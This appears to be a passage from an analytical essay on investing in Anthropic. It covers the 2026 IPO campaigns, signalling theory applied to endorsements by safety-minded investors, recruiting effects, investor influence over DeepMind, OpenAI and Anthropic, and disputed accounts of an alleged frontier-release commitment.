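Overall demand can change how much a company raises by tens of billions of dollars. Anthropic first planned to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78. At the middle of that range, it would have raised about $61 billion, $20 billion less than it did. The valuation being discussed also fell before the sale, from $2 trillion in early October to about $1.5 trillion. No reporting connects that fall to fears about safety, and slowing growth is a simpler explanation.

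Individual investors could not have stopped the sale by themselves. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that Anthropic set aside up to 20 per cent of the shares for them. That portion was worth at most $16 billion, and institutions could have bought all of those shares. To stop the sale, a boycott would have had to include the pension funds, asset managers and technology companies that placed the biggest orders. Several of those technology companies sell computing equipment or services to Anthropic, which gives them a commercial reason to invest.

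### The campaign against the offering

The most prominent request to stop the sale came from Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, who manages its public pension funds. On 15 October, Reuters reported that he had written to Dario Amodei urging Anthropic to delay the sale until it had dealt with concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development (CNA's *NYC Comptroller Levine urges Anthropic to pause US IPO*). Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, and Levine argued that the same prudence should apply to "the timing of an IPO" (AFP, in Daily Sabah's *Anthropic asked to delay IPO over AI security concerns*).

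Levine objected mainly on AI safety grounds, although he also argued that investors needed to assess these risks. In May he had joined two other pension officials in objecting to the listing of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company (NYC Comptroller, 2026), because they thought its proposed governance structure favoured management to an extreme degree.

The New York City Comptroller had little money to withhold. The city's funds held over $325 billion, but only about $7 million of it was in Anthropic, through private equity funds. The day after the letter became public, 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) cited a social media post that said the company had contacted him. If so, his office may have drawn more attention than the size of the holding. The offering went ahead five weeks later.

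On 18 November, the day before trading began, a group of researchers, executives and academics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of warning about AI systems that improve themselves while racing to build them first. They also said it had weakened its safety pledges, lobbied for rules that suited it, and used its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that led the effort, later reported more than 1,000 signatories in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*.

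The signatories object to danger from AI, concentrated power and what they see as misleading branding, though they probably differ in how much weight they give each. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone. Guillaume Verdon is known for campaigning to speed up AI. Some signatories run AI companies.

Max Tegmark, a physicist who signed the statement and chairs the Future of Life Institute, urged would-be buyers to think twice before risking "the lives of their loved ones", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). The statement itself contains no appeal against buying the shares. There was little time left to affect the sale, because Anthropic set its share price the same day, above the range it had advertised.

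Other critics were worried about money. Senator Elizabeth Warren wrote to Amodei in October that the offering could bring volatility and risk into the financial system, Stan reports. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, objected to how firmly the founders would control the company and thought buyers should get a much larger discount because of it, The Business Times reports. An investor could share either concern without believing that AI might be catastrophic. A lower share price could resolve Damodaran's concern, but it would do much less to satisfy someone who thinks Anthropic should not be building these systems.

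### Funds that buy without deciding to

Levine's office told AFP that the city's funds would "automatically become long-term investors" in Anthropic once its shares entered the Russell 3000. The Russell 3000 is a list of about 3,000 of the largest American companies, and the city uses it to guide its investments.

An index fund is meant to give its savers the same return as a list of companies, so it holds shares in every company on the list, in proportion to the value of each company's shares available for trading. When the firm that maintains the list adds a company, the fund buys its shares without judging whether the company is well run or safe. The fund usually buys on the exchange, so its money goes to other shareholders.

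Anthropic's weight in these funds should be small at first. The Business Times reports that only about 6 per cent of the company is on offer, and many early holders must wait before they can sell. As more shares become available to trade, index funds will have to buy more of them whether or not Anthropic is dangerous, which will give early investors a steady group of buyers.

A saver who wants no stake in Anthropic would therefore have to switch from an ordinary index fund to one that excludes the company. Even then, she would probably own some of it indirectly, because Amazon holds around 15 per cent of Anthropic's outstanding shares and Google about 14 per cent, and both are among the largest companies in any broad American fund.

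Pension officials have used this difficulty to argue that asset managers should instead use their votes and press companies directly. In *State Officials' Letter to Asset Managers*, Cohen, Ma and colleagues (2025) told the head of the investment firm BlackRock that the 100 largest companies made up over 70 per cent of the American market, and that such holdings were "structurally inescapable" for many big investors. Brad Lander, Levine's predecessor, also signed.

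### Selling or voting

*Exit versus Voice* (Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, 2022) compares selling shares with keeping them and voting. In its model, shareholders care at least slightly about other people, and those who keep their shares can vote on whether the company should pay to avoid harming others.

Suppose a company could prevent $1.5 million of harm by paying $1 million. A shareholder who owns a ten-thousandth of the company would lose $100 if it paid, while everyone together would be $500,000 better off. If she values a dollar for others at a tenth of a cent, that gain is worth $500 to her, so she votes for the company to pay. If most shareholders care about others as much as she does and have similarly small stakes, the vote passes and the company prevents the harm.

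Selling shares works less well than voting because other investors buy them as they become cheaper, which removes most of the pressure on the company. Broccardo, Hart and Zingales conclude that voting produces the best outcome for society if a majority of investors are even slightly concerned about others, whereas selling does so only if all investors are strongly concerned. Selling works better than voting when most investors are purely selfish, because they would outvote the rest, while sales by a concerned minority could still lower the price a little.

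The case for voting depends on shareholders agreeing about what is harmful, spreading their money across many companies, and being able to make management obey. Anthropic's shareholders may not agree, since some believe that a careful company at the frontier makes catastrophe less likely. They also can't make management obey, because the founders' special share outvotes them on general matters. Hart signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, and people can make that kind of public criticism without owning shares.

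## What an investor's approval tells other people

Dai declined to invest partly because he did not want to endorse Anthropic. Tallinn agrees that this was a serious consideration and says it made him hesitate too. He says that around the time of the first round he discussed it on a call with Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, two of the most pessimistic people in the field. He does not say what they advised.

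### When an act carries information

The economist Michael Spence set out the theory of signalling in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his best-known example, a good worker produces 2 units of value and a poor worker produces 1, but employers can't tell them apart. Schooling makes neither more productive, and each year of it takes a poor worker 1 unit of effort and a good worker half a unit. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of schooling and 1 to everyone else. A good worker would gain 1 in pay for 0.75 units of effort, so he studies, but a poor worker would need 1.5 units for the same gain, so he doesn't. Employers can then use schooling to identify the good workers.

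If schooling cost a capable worker as much as a less capable one, both would make the same choice, and employers would learn nothing about ability from a diploma. In general, an act is evidence of a hidden quality only if people who have the quality are more likely to do it than people who don't.

For Anthropic in 2021, the hidden quality was how careful its leaders would be under pressure. An investment was evidence of carefulness only if the investor was more likely to back a careful company than a careless one. Someone who fears catastrophe and thinks his money speeds a company up has a strong reason to prefer careful companies. But if he thinks others would have supplied the same money, he has less reason to be selective, because he sees no harm in backing a careless company. So the more firmly Tallinn believes others would have supplied the money, the less anyone should infer about Anthropic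 from his investment. His policy of displacing money from careless investors also weakens the inference, since it gives him a reason to buy into companies he distrusts.

The terms of an investment can also reveal something about the founders. Founders who give a worried investor a vote or a board seat accept a constraint that careless founders would dislike more than careful founders would. Shares without votes constrain nobody, so founders of either kind would offer them. If Dai remembers the proposed SPV correctly, nobody could have learned much about Anthropic's founders from their willingness to take his money.

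Different people also want to know different things. A recruit may ask whether she could work for the company's leaders with a clear conscience, while another investor mostly wants to know whether the company will succeed. Someone thinking of founding another AI company might look at whether people who fear AI will fund a new competitor. Officials and the public have to decide how much to trust what the company says about its technology.

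### Endorsement in ordinary startups

Researchers have mostly studied endorsement in companies that nobody feared would cause a catastrophe. In *Interorganizational Endorsements and the Performance of Entrepreneurial Ventures* (1999), Toby Stuart, Ha Hoang and Ralph Hybels followed about 300 venture-backed American biotechnology companies. Companies with prominent corporate partners and shareholders went public sooner and at higher valuations than similar companies without them. Prominent partners may have picked better companies, and statistical controls can't fully account for this because partners have information that researchers don't.

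David Hsu reduced this problem in *What Do Entrepreneurs Pay for Venture Capital Affiliation?* (2004). He collected the first financing offers that venture firms made to about 150 startups. He compared competing offers to the same company, so differences between companies could not explain the result. Founders were about three times as likely to accept an offer from a firm with a high reputation, and such firms bought shares at a discount of 10 to 14 per cent. The founders were paying for the investor's name, advice and contacts, though Hsu's prices do not show how much each was worth to them.

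Anthropic could have afforded a discount of that size. If Dai's valuation of $1 billion is right and includes the new money, the founders sold 12.4 per cent of the company. Without a 12 per cent discount, they would have sold about 11.1 per cent for the same sum. Tallinn's remark about a better valuation elsewhere fits this pattern, but if the founders mainly wanted to avoid venture capital, they accepted a lower valuation for the sake of independence rather than an investor's reputation.

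The closest evidence on recruits comes from an experiment on AngelList Talent, a website for startup jobs, described in *Do Startups Benefit from Their Investors' Reputation?* by Shai Bernstein, Kunal Mehta, Richard Townsend and Ting Xu (2022). The website randomly chose which job seekers saw a label showing that a startup had a top-tier investor. The same startup attracted more interest from those who saw the label, and the effect was stronger for younger companies. A label showing that the startup had recently raised money made no difference. Since only the label varied, the added interest must have come from the investor's reputation, not from better advice or a better company.

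So well-known investors probably help a young company hire. But these studies measured interest, prices and commercial success, so they don't show that job seekers can tell how safe a company is from who invested in it. A venture firm earns its reputation through results that everyone eventually sees, and if it keeps backing failures it loses money and standing. Investors in AI companies face no comparable test of how well they judge a company's carefulness. A reckless company may be very profitable for years, and its investors will look clever in the meantime. Tallinn had also invested early in DeepMind, which Google bought in 2014, so a recruit with no interest in safety could have taken his name as a sign that Anthropic would succeed.

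### A recruit's inference in numbers

Suppose a recruit thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a new AI company is careful. She then learns that a well-known investor who worries about AI has bought shares in it. He backs 60 per cent of the careful companies that ask him for money and 30 per cent of the careless ones.

Out of 100 such companies, 40 would be careful and 60 careless. He would back 24 of the careful ones and 18 of the careless ones, 42 in all. The recruit should therefore raise her estimate to 24 out of 42, or 57 per cent. If she knew he had turned the company down, her estimate should fall to 28 per cent, because only 16 of the 58 companies he would reject are careful.

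Now suppose he is less selective and backs half of the careless companies, perhaps because he thinks they will get the money anyway. He then backs 24 careful companies and 30 careless ones, so his investment is much weaker evidence.

| What the recruit learns | If he backs 60% of careful and 30% of careless companies | If he backs 60% of careful and 50% of careless companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
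| He invested | 57% | 44% |
| He was asked and refused | 28% | 35% |
| Nothing about his decision | 40% | 40% |

If a recruit will join only a company that she thinks is more likely careful than not, the selective investor's approval changes her decision and the less selective investor's doesn't. The main risk is that she assumes the less selective investor is selective. A recruit in 2021 could easily have made that mistake about Tallinn. She would have known that he feared AI, but probably not that he was trying to displace careless money, which he explained to Semafor only in 2023. Outsiders still don't know which AI companies he has turned down, so they can't estimate how selective he is.

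A second endorsement adds less than the first if the two investors think alike. If another investor with the same habits as the selective one decided independently, his investment would raise her estimate from 57 to 73 per cent, but if he followed the first, her estimate should stay at 57. Tallinn says his policy is in practice correlated with Moskovitz's, and Anthropic's announcement named both men. A reader who had already seen Moskovitz's name should therefore have learned less from Tallinn's, and Tallinn's refusal to invest would have removed only part of the endorsement.

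Refusals have the opposite problem, because companies announce who invested but not who declined. Suppose the company asked ten selective investors, each deciding independently, and three accepted. A recruit who knew only that three respected investors had accepted would raise her estimate from 40 to 84 per cent. If she knew about all ten decisions, her estimate would fall to about 10 per cent, since three acceptances out of ten is what a careless company could expect. Nobody has published how many people Anthropic invited in 2021 or how many declined, so the size of the distortion in that case is unknown.

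### Dai's suspicion about the invitations

Dai did not want to endorse either the founding of another AI company or the people who ran this one, and buying shares would have suggested that he approved of both. An investor could trust the founders and still think that the world had too many AI companies, or could want OpenAI to have a competitor but doubt the people who ran this one.

His suspicion that Anthropic invited rationalists and effective altruists to get such approval is an inference, which he marks with the word "apparently". No document or statement from the founders confirms it. Founders usually ask people they know for money, and Anthropic's founders knew many people in these communities. If Midha is right that nearly every venture firm he approached refused, the founders also had a financial reason to ask widely.

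The size of the investments would help settle this, but Dai does not say how much he could have invested. Small contributions from many people bring in little money compared with a lead investor's, so a company that made an effort to collect them probably wanted something besides cash. It might have wanted approval, or to let friends share in the gains.

Dai's argument for abstaining doesn't depend on what Anthropic intended, since recruits might have read his investment as approval even if the founders had never thought of that. But it only works if people find out about the investment, and most of the public probably never would have, because he would have invested through an SPV.

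The people most likely to hear of an investment by Dai were those in his social circles, including many of Anthropic's potential recruits. Dai's opinion could have mattered more to these recruits than Schmidt's, even though far fewer people had heard of Dai. His investment would have been a weak signal to most people, but perhaps a fairly strong one to a few hundred whom Anthropic wanted to hire.

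### Did approval help Anthropic hire?

In the discussion that followed Dai's account, another participant made the much stronger claim that most of Anthropic's early talent worked there because people concerned with safety seemed to endorse it. The commenter argued that the company's value depended on that talent, so a very large part of its valuation depended on the endorsement, and more investment from such people would have added to it.

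Tallinn, answering a different critic in the other LessWrong discussion, thought it plausible that pointing to investors who shared the company's aims had helped it make its first hires, but said this was unclear to him. The concession has some weight because it doesn't help his defence. Still, even an investor who led the round sees little of why people accept job offers.

The commenter's claim covers much more than investors' approval. The people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic had worked together and could judge each other directly. Others could look at the founders' published research, or at which of their friends had already joined. All of this might make a company seem "endorsed by safety people", and it would have existed even if a venture firm had provided all the money. So even if approval brought in most of the early staff, investors might deserve only a small share of the credit.

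One employee who joined Anthropic in 2021 explained why on LessWrong in 2025. He had thought the company was an extraordinarily good way to help AI go well for humanity, and he still did. He had also written down conditions under which he would quit, some before he joined and some later. They include a severe or wilful violation of the company's safety policy, and misleading the public about it. He does not mention the investors. His conditions suggest he meant to judge the company by its conduct, which is some evidence against the idea that recruits relied on the names in a funding announcement. But this is one person's short account, written four years later, and people often don't know or remember what first made an employer seem respectable.

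Joe Carlsmith's *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* gives a much longer account of a decision to join. Carlsmith, a philosopher, had worked since 2019 at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Moskovitz and his wife finance, and moved to Anthropic in 2025 to help design Claude's character. By then he had years of the company's conduct to go on, whereas a recruit in 2021 had almost none, so we can't infer from his case what persuaded the early staff.

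Other evidence concerns Anthropic's general reputation. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Dear Anthropic people, please don't release Claude* thought that many newer people in AI safety felt positively about the company by default because of its association with effective altruism, which included investors, employees and friends from that movement. Another critic claims that dozens of people at Anthropic work on making models more capable who would refuse to do the same work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The critic gives no names or survey to support the number. If the claim is true, Anthropic's reputation has brought people into work they would otherwise have avoided, as well as moving staff between rivals.

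Fortune (2024) suggested that distrust of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, might be helping Anthropic and others attract researchers. Jan Leike, who had led safety research at OpenAI, had just left for Anthropic, complaining that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products". His explanation did not mention Anthropic's shareholders. A company's reputation for safety clearly mattered to researchers like him, but his move does not show how much Tallinn's investment three years earlier had contributed to Anthropic's reputation.

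Other outside endorsers may have mattered more than investors. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers that do good, lists openings at AI companies on its job board. In *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* (Ellen, 2024), Remmelt Ellen argues that looking serious about safety helps these companies recruit idealistic researchers, lobby politicians and sell to consumers. He complains that the board describes such jobs as handpicked, while many readers click straight through to the application without seeing any warning. A staff member replied that 80,000 Hours had published its reasons at length and thought that working at these companies, sometimes even outside safety teams, could be the best step for some readers.

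A reader then asked whether recommending the jobs made the companies look more ethical, since people know 80,000 Hours for wanting to do good. The question applies equally to Tallinn, but a job board reaches people while they are choosing where to work. Persuading 80,000 Hours to change its listings might therefore have done more to reduce Anthropic's appeal to worried engineers than persuading one investor to decline.

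If investors' names did bring in recruits, whether this was harmful depends on what those people would have done otherwise. An engineer who would have joined OpenAI instead adds little to the total speed of AI development, but one who would have stayed in a university or done safety research elsewhere may add more. One commenter on Ellen's post argued that if safety-minded people turn down these jobs, companies will hire people who care less about safety and still make themselves look safe, only slightly less effectively. Answering a different question, Ellen had argued that if 80,000 Hours and similar organisations stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would become aware that the work might need to be restricted.

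The commenter's argument is stronger for a well-funded company in 2024 than for Anthropic in 2021. A famous employer can replace most candidates who turn it down with someone nearly as good. A company of a few dozen people trying to train very large models depends on unusual skills, and its first hires help attract the next ones. If endorsement helped Anthropic hire at all, it probably helped most in the first year or two, before the company had products and research results to attract people.

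### Other investors, founders and officials

The first announcement seems to have done little to attract venture firms, which were still mostly staying away in 2023. Tallinn's explanation is that investors assume successful companies are good for the world, so an endorsement of carefulness would not impress them. Outside AI, he can't remember anyone seriously worrying that a startup would do more harm than good. He says investors also find it harder to raise money if they admit to doubts. He recalls an event in San Francisco where leading technology executives said they wanted to create lots of "externalities" (effects on third parties), as if these could only be good.

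A safety-minded lead investor could have reassured investors who feared AI while leaving a venture partner, who had different concerns, unmoved. According to a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, written after the second round, most of the $580 million came from rationalists and effective altruists whom Anthropic's safety pitch had convinced. FTX supplied most of the money, and no public record shows whether Bankman-Fried cared that Tallinn had invested first. He and Tallinn belonged to overlapping circles and would have had other ways of hearing about the company.

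In the week Anthropic launched, Matthew Clifford, an investor in startups, wrote in his newsletter *Thoughts in Between* that people had almost come to accept that startups could not compete directly with DeepMind and OpenAI. Anthropic's first round of $124 million was evidence to would-be founders that startups could at least try. The same amount from a venture firm would have been the same evidence, so an investor's abstaining would have kept it from founders only if the round had failed or shrunk as a result.

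Investment from people who feared AI could suggest that they approved of building more of it, which a venture firm's investment could not have done. Astral Codex Ten describes how unusual this is by imagining a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental campaigners go to the same parties and a famous campaigner might become a coal baron. It points out that safety proponents had helped to found DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that they kept leading investment in such companies. These companies are an obvious precedent for a founder who shares these fears and wants to start another. Dai's worry about endorsing "another AI lab" is most plausible here, because one investment could encourage people who never deal with Anthropic.

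It is hard to show that this precedent encouraged any particular founder. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, put safety in its name and raised its money largely from venture firms. By then a founder could make the same pitch without backers known for their fear of AI. DeepMind and OpenAI had also both begun with talk of the dangers, before Anthropic existed. Tallinn's investment in 2021 continued an established practice, so refusing might have weakened it but would hardly have ended it.

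Clifford also thought it unsurprising that Moskovitz and Tallinn had invested, given that Anthropic called itself a safety company. A careless company could have described itself the same way and perhaps attracted the same people. Readers who reasoned as Clifford did therefore had little reason to think better of Anthropic because of its investors.

There is less evidence about how an investor's approval influences officials and the public than about how it influences other audiences. By the time governments were paying close attention to Anthropic, it had products, written safety policies and a record of lobbying, which were better guides to its behaviour than a list of its shareholders from 2021. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses the company of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, but it is hard to trace any part of that reputation to a particular investor.

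The same investors' backing also gives people who distrust effective altruists a reason to trust Anthropic less. One critic cites early investment by Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried, three of the largest funders of effective altruism, as evidence that the company has understated its ties to that movement.

### Investing with a disclaimer

One commenter thought Dai could have invested in Anthropic and still criticised it in public, and could have told people not to read his investment as approval.

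In the worked example, a disclaimer helps if it corrects the recruit's idea of how the investor chooses. Suppose she thinks he backs only 30 per cent of careless companies, and he explains that he backs 50 per cent because they will find the money anyway. If she believes him, her estimate of the chance that the company is careful falls from 57 to 44 per cent. This removes most of the endorsement's effect, and he can keep his shares.

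A disclaimer only helps if the recruit hears it. Anthropic's announcement named Tallinn, and the press copied it. A disclaimer on an investor's website or in a forum comment would have reached far fewer people. If one recruit in five hears it, the average estimate falls only from 57 to about 55 per cent. The disclaimer would work much better if the company printed it beside the investor's name, but few founders would want that in a funding announcement.

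A disclaimer also takes little effort to write, so a reader may reasonably give more weight to the investment than to what the investor wrote about it. The disclaimer might persuade her that he doubts the founders and still leave her thinking that his doubts can't be very serious. It would do even less to change the message to would-be founders, who could conclude that people who call a new AI company dangerous will fund it anyway.

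Another participant replied to the commenter that companies shut critical investors out of later funding rounds. If they do, other people can't tell whether a silent shareholder is satisfied or just protecting their access to those rounds.

Carlsmith did something similar as an employee. Before he started at Anthropic, he published his views on the company and on safety-minded people working at such companies. He said he was speaking only for himself and disclosed that he had first shown the post to the company's communications staff. A recruit who reads it learns more than she would from an announcement that he had been hired. An investor could also publish a few thousand words of reasons, which would be harder to mistake for simple approval than a name on a list of investors.

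### Publishing concerns before investing

The critic who questioned Tallinn on LessWrong asked whether Tallinn often had specific concerns that a startup would do more harm than good, but invested because venture firms would have funded it anyway. If so, the critic suggested, Tallinn could go further and publish those concerns before investing. Engineers thinking of applying would know what to watch for, and the list might help others hold executives to account.

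Unlike a general disclaimer, a specific concern gives outsiders something they can check later, such as whether a company has committed to when it would stop training a model. An investor who publishes the concern before the deal closes also risks losing their place in the round, which makes the concern more believable than a caveat written afterwards.

Whether founders accept money from an investor who has publicly listed what could go wrong would also be informative. Founders who expect to behave well lose little by accepting, while those who expect to cut corners would be giving their critics a list of failures to look for. This is close to Spence's example, in which the diploma is easier for the good worker to earn. The founders' response would not separate the two groups perfectly, because careful founders also dislike bad publicity, and optimistic ones may sincerely expect to meet every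 concern and then fail.

Tallinn agreed with the critic that investing can look like approval, but did not say whether he would publish such a list. Confidentiality would be one difficulty, as it was for Dai, whose view of Amodei came from a private document. An investor who examines a company closely before a round will often have the same problem, because he knows most about the things he has agreed to keep confidential. He could instead publish general conditions that reveal nothing confidential, such as "I will invest only in AI companies that let outsiders test their models." Anyone could then compare those conditions with his later investments.

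### Refusing in public

A refusal lowers the recruit's estimate to 28 per cent only if she knows about it. The earliest public mention of his own refusal that Dai can point to dates from 2023, two years after the round. Anthropic had about 40 employees in the spring of 2022, so the recruits the early-talent claim is about had joined before they could have read it. A few may have heard about it privately, but the rest lacked only his endorsement and had no warning from him.

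Refusing privately still had some value if the alternative was a visible investment. In the example, the recruit stays at 40 per cent instead of rising to 57, while a public refusal would have lowered her to 28. The private refusal therefore achieved somewhat more than half of what a public one would have, on the generous assumption that she would otherwise have learned of his investment.

The reason for a refusal also matters. Investors decline most offers because of the price, the risk or a lack of cash. Suppose the selective investor is short of money and turns down half of the companies he would otherwise have backed. He then backs 30 per cent of careful companies and 15 per cent of careless ones. His investments are as informative as before, but a known refusal lowers the recruit's estimate only to 35 per cent, because it often has nothing to do with safety. This is why one reader asked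 Dai for older proof that he had declined because of the danger. An investor who wants his refusal to inform anyone has to give the reason, preferably before the shares have risen or fallen.

Publicly refusing to invest also has drawbacks. The commenter who recommended a disclaimer told Dai that he had already shown he was sincere, and warned against a "purity spiral", in which people compete to prove themselves the least compromised. Refusals would then reveal more about people's wish to look principled than about the companies. The danger is greatest when people give up little by refusing, as when they were never seriously going to invest.

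Astral Codex Ten argues more broadly against shaming AI companies. Shaming would do the most damage to the companies most sensitive to it, which the post took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and might give the lead to competitors who care less. Open hostility could also lose safety researchers their access to models and their reputation among the AI researchers they need to recruit. But the post is arguing against a campaign, and one investor calmly explaining why he declined is much milder than that. If Dai had published a page of reasons in May 2021, without quoting anything private, Anthropic would very probably still have closed its round, and its first recruits could have read a worried insider's doubts alongside the names of Tallinn and Moskovitz.

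## Influence on the company, and the stake's influence on the investor

Besides taking the place of careless investors, Tallinn wanted some influence over the AI companies whose shares he bought. In *Pausing the AI Revolution?*, a spring 2023 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, he said he had invested in companies doing basic AI research for that influence, not to make money. He didn't want to speed them up, so he tried to own "just enough to have a voice".

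In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman used "voice" to mean attempts to change an organisation from inside instead of leaving it. An investor's voice is the influence she has through votes, board seats or private advice. If it works, a worried investor who abstains gives up something valuable, because whoever invests in her place may never use that influence for safety. But owning shares may also change what she wants to push for.

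### Kinds of voice

A vote lets a shareholder help elect directors and approve a few large decisions, such as a merger. A small shareholder's vote matters little unless the others are almost evenly split. A director has more power, because the board sees the company's plans and can replace the chief executive. But a director owes a duty to the company, not to the investor who proposed her, and on a board of seven she needs three allies to win. A board observer, as Moskovitz was at Anthropic, hears most of the same discussions but must rely on persuasion.

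Investors can also attach written conditions to their money, such as a ban on military uses or a right to be told about new models before release. These conditions can bind founders who later change their minds, provided someone has the right to enforce them and is willing to do so. Having founders who answer the investor's calls requires no agreement, but it gives the investor no power over the company.

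Tallinn relies heavily on private access to founders. He tells them that he is investing his own money, has no boss, can afford to forgo profits, and won't push them to take a defence contract they feel uneasy about. He says founders usually respond well to this, which seems plausible. But promising to take their side also limits his influence, because it only helps founders be careful if they already want to be.

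### DeepMind before and after Google

Tallinn's investment fund joined DeepMind's second and third funding rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company. He eventually became a director too. A 1 per cent stake would almost never decide a vote, so his influence must have come from his board seat and his friendship with Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, whom he had first approached at a conference.

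Elon Musk also invested in DeepMind. He told CNBC in 2014 that he was not looking for a return and wanted to keep an eye on AI because it might be dangerous. His stake may have helped him see how fast the field was moving, but it gave him no way to stop Google from buying DeepMind in January 2014. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Musk tried to arrange financing to buy the company himself but failed.

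DeepMind's founders won more concessions from Google than any of their early investors had won from DeepMind. They made the sale conditional on a ban on military use of their technology and on a special board to oversee its ethics and safety. Hal Hodson (2019) reported in *DeepMind and Google* that a signed agreement gave this board control of any AGI that DeepMind might build.

The board seems to have done very little. Parmy Olson's *Supremacy* (2024) describes a meeting at SpaceX in 2015, and within months Musk had helped found OpenAI as a rival. DeepMind's leaders spent years asking Google for a more independent legal structure, until Google ended the talks in 2021. The military condition also weakened. Billy Perrigo (2024) reported in *Workers at Google DeepMind Push Company to Drop Military Contracts* that about 200 employees had signed a protest letter. In February 2025, Google removed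 from its published principles a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

The agreement Hodson described may still matter, since its main clause applies only once AGI exists. But the early investors can't enforce it. They lost their votes and seats when they sold their shares to Google, and the founders who negotiated the conditions became Google employees.

### The OpenAI board seat

Open Philanthropy gained a seat on OpenAI's board through a gift. OpenAI was a non-profit in 2017 and had no shares to sell, so the foundation promised it $30 million over three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran the foundation, joined the board. Fortune (2025) reports that he served until 2021. Newsio quotes Open Philanthropy as saying at the time that it wanted "to help play a role in OpenAI's approach to safety".

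During those four years, OpenAI published a charter promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it instead. It also released GPT-2, an early language model, in stages because it feared misuse. In the same period it set up a for-profit subsidiary, took $1 billion from Microsoft and built GPT-3, after which the group that later founded Anthropic left.

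Little public evidence supports either crediting Karnofsky with the charter and the cautious release or blaming him for failing to prevent the rest, because he has not published a record of what he argued for or how he voted. Dario Amodei wrote most of the charter while he worked at OpenAI, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, so OpenAI might have adopted it without Karnofsky.

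Open Philanthropy explained in detail why it wanted its seat on OpenAI's board, but it has said much less about what the seat achieved. Karnofsky later joined Anthropic, which suggests he still believed in influencing AI companies from inside. But he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, so his choice of employer is weak evidence of how he judged his time on the board.

In November 2023, two years after he left, OpenAI's board used its strongest power and dismissed Sam Altman. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, was one of the directors who voted to dismiss him. The directors had no legal duty to increase profits for shareholders. Even so, Altman was back within five days, after pressure from Microsoft, venture investors and OpenAI's staff, many of whom owned valuable stakes. Two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned.

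Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but it supplied most of the company's money and computers and offered jobs to employees who wanted to leave. The directors' formal power was not enough because the company could not work without people who disagreed with them. A worried investor with one of seven board seats can expect the same difficulty and would have fewer votes than those directors had together.

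### What Anthropic's first backers obtained

If Dai's memory of his proposed terms is right, he would have had no vote, no board seat and no say over the manager who voted the pooled shares. His only means of influence would have been private access, which he already had to some extent. He had read one of Amodei's private documents on safety, and Anthropic had sought him out. Buying shares would therefore have added little to his influence.

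As lead investor, Tallinn was in a much better position to make requests. He told Semafor that he had wanted a director he trusted rather than a board seat for himself, and had argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who worked at Open Philanthropy. Muehlhauser joined Anthropic's board and stayed until May 2024.

Tallinn was a director of Anthropic in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Neither Anthropic nor the other AI companies he had funded signed it, which disappointed him. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, told Semafor that the company has a policy of not signing petitions.

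Anthropic's failure to sign one letter is a poor measure of a director's influence, since the company could have shared the letter's concerns and still thought the proposal unworkable. Tallinn complained more broadly that these companies worried in private but did not act on their concerns in public. This suggests that his private access did more to win their agreement than to change what they did.

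The best candidate for successful investor influence is Anthropic's decision in 2022 to hold back the first version of Claude. But the founders had left OpenAI partly over safety, and they might have waited without any encouragement from investors.

### What Anthropic's leaders said about the frontier

Several early supporters believe Amodei privately gave them an assurance about how far Anthropic would push AI capabilities. Moskovitz reportedly believed the company had a policy of not advancing the frontier. In March 2024, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and presented it as more capable than its competitors' best models. People who had heard of the supposed policy then asked what had happened to it.

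The accounts differ both in what they claim and in how directly they reach the public:

| Whose account | What they understood | How it reached the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Moskovitz | Anthropic had a policy of not advancing the frontier | Others quoted a post that is no longer online |
| Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI | Anthropic would train frontier models but release only second-best ones | First-hand, about a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 |
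| Nishad Singh of FTX | Much the same as Moskovitz | A critic of Anthropic reported it |
| Some Anthropic employees | This was a priority at the time, never a commitment | Someone who talked to them at a party reported it |

Gwern's account is the most detailed, and it fits Anthropic's behaviour in 2023, because the company's first two public models were weaker than GPT-4. But Gwern spoke with Amodei after the first two funding rounds, so his account is good evidence of how Amodei described the release policy in late 2022 and much weaker evidence of what Amodei told investors in 2021.

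Anthropic's early public statements could reflect either a promise to hold back or a preference for doing so. It wrote in 2023 that it had trained Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and released it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Its leaders also said in an early podcast interview that they should not race ahead or build much bigger models than other organisations.

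Journalists later obtained a pitch in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. Some critics conclude that Anthropic misled either these investors or the ones worried about safety. Gwern disagrees. He points out that a company could keep its best models private and release them only when a rival caught up. Newcomers would then see little point in spending billions to compete, so Anthropic could stay well ahead of them without ever releasing the strongest model first.

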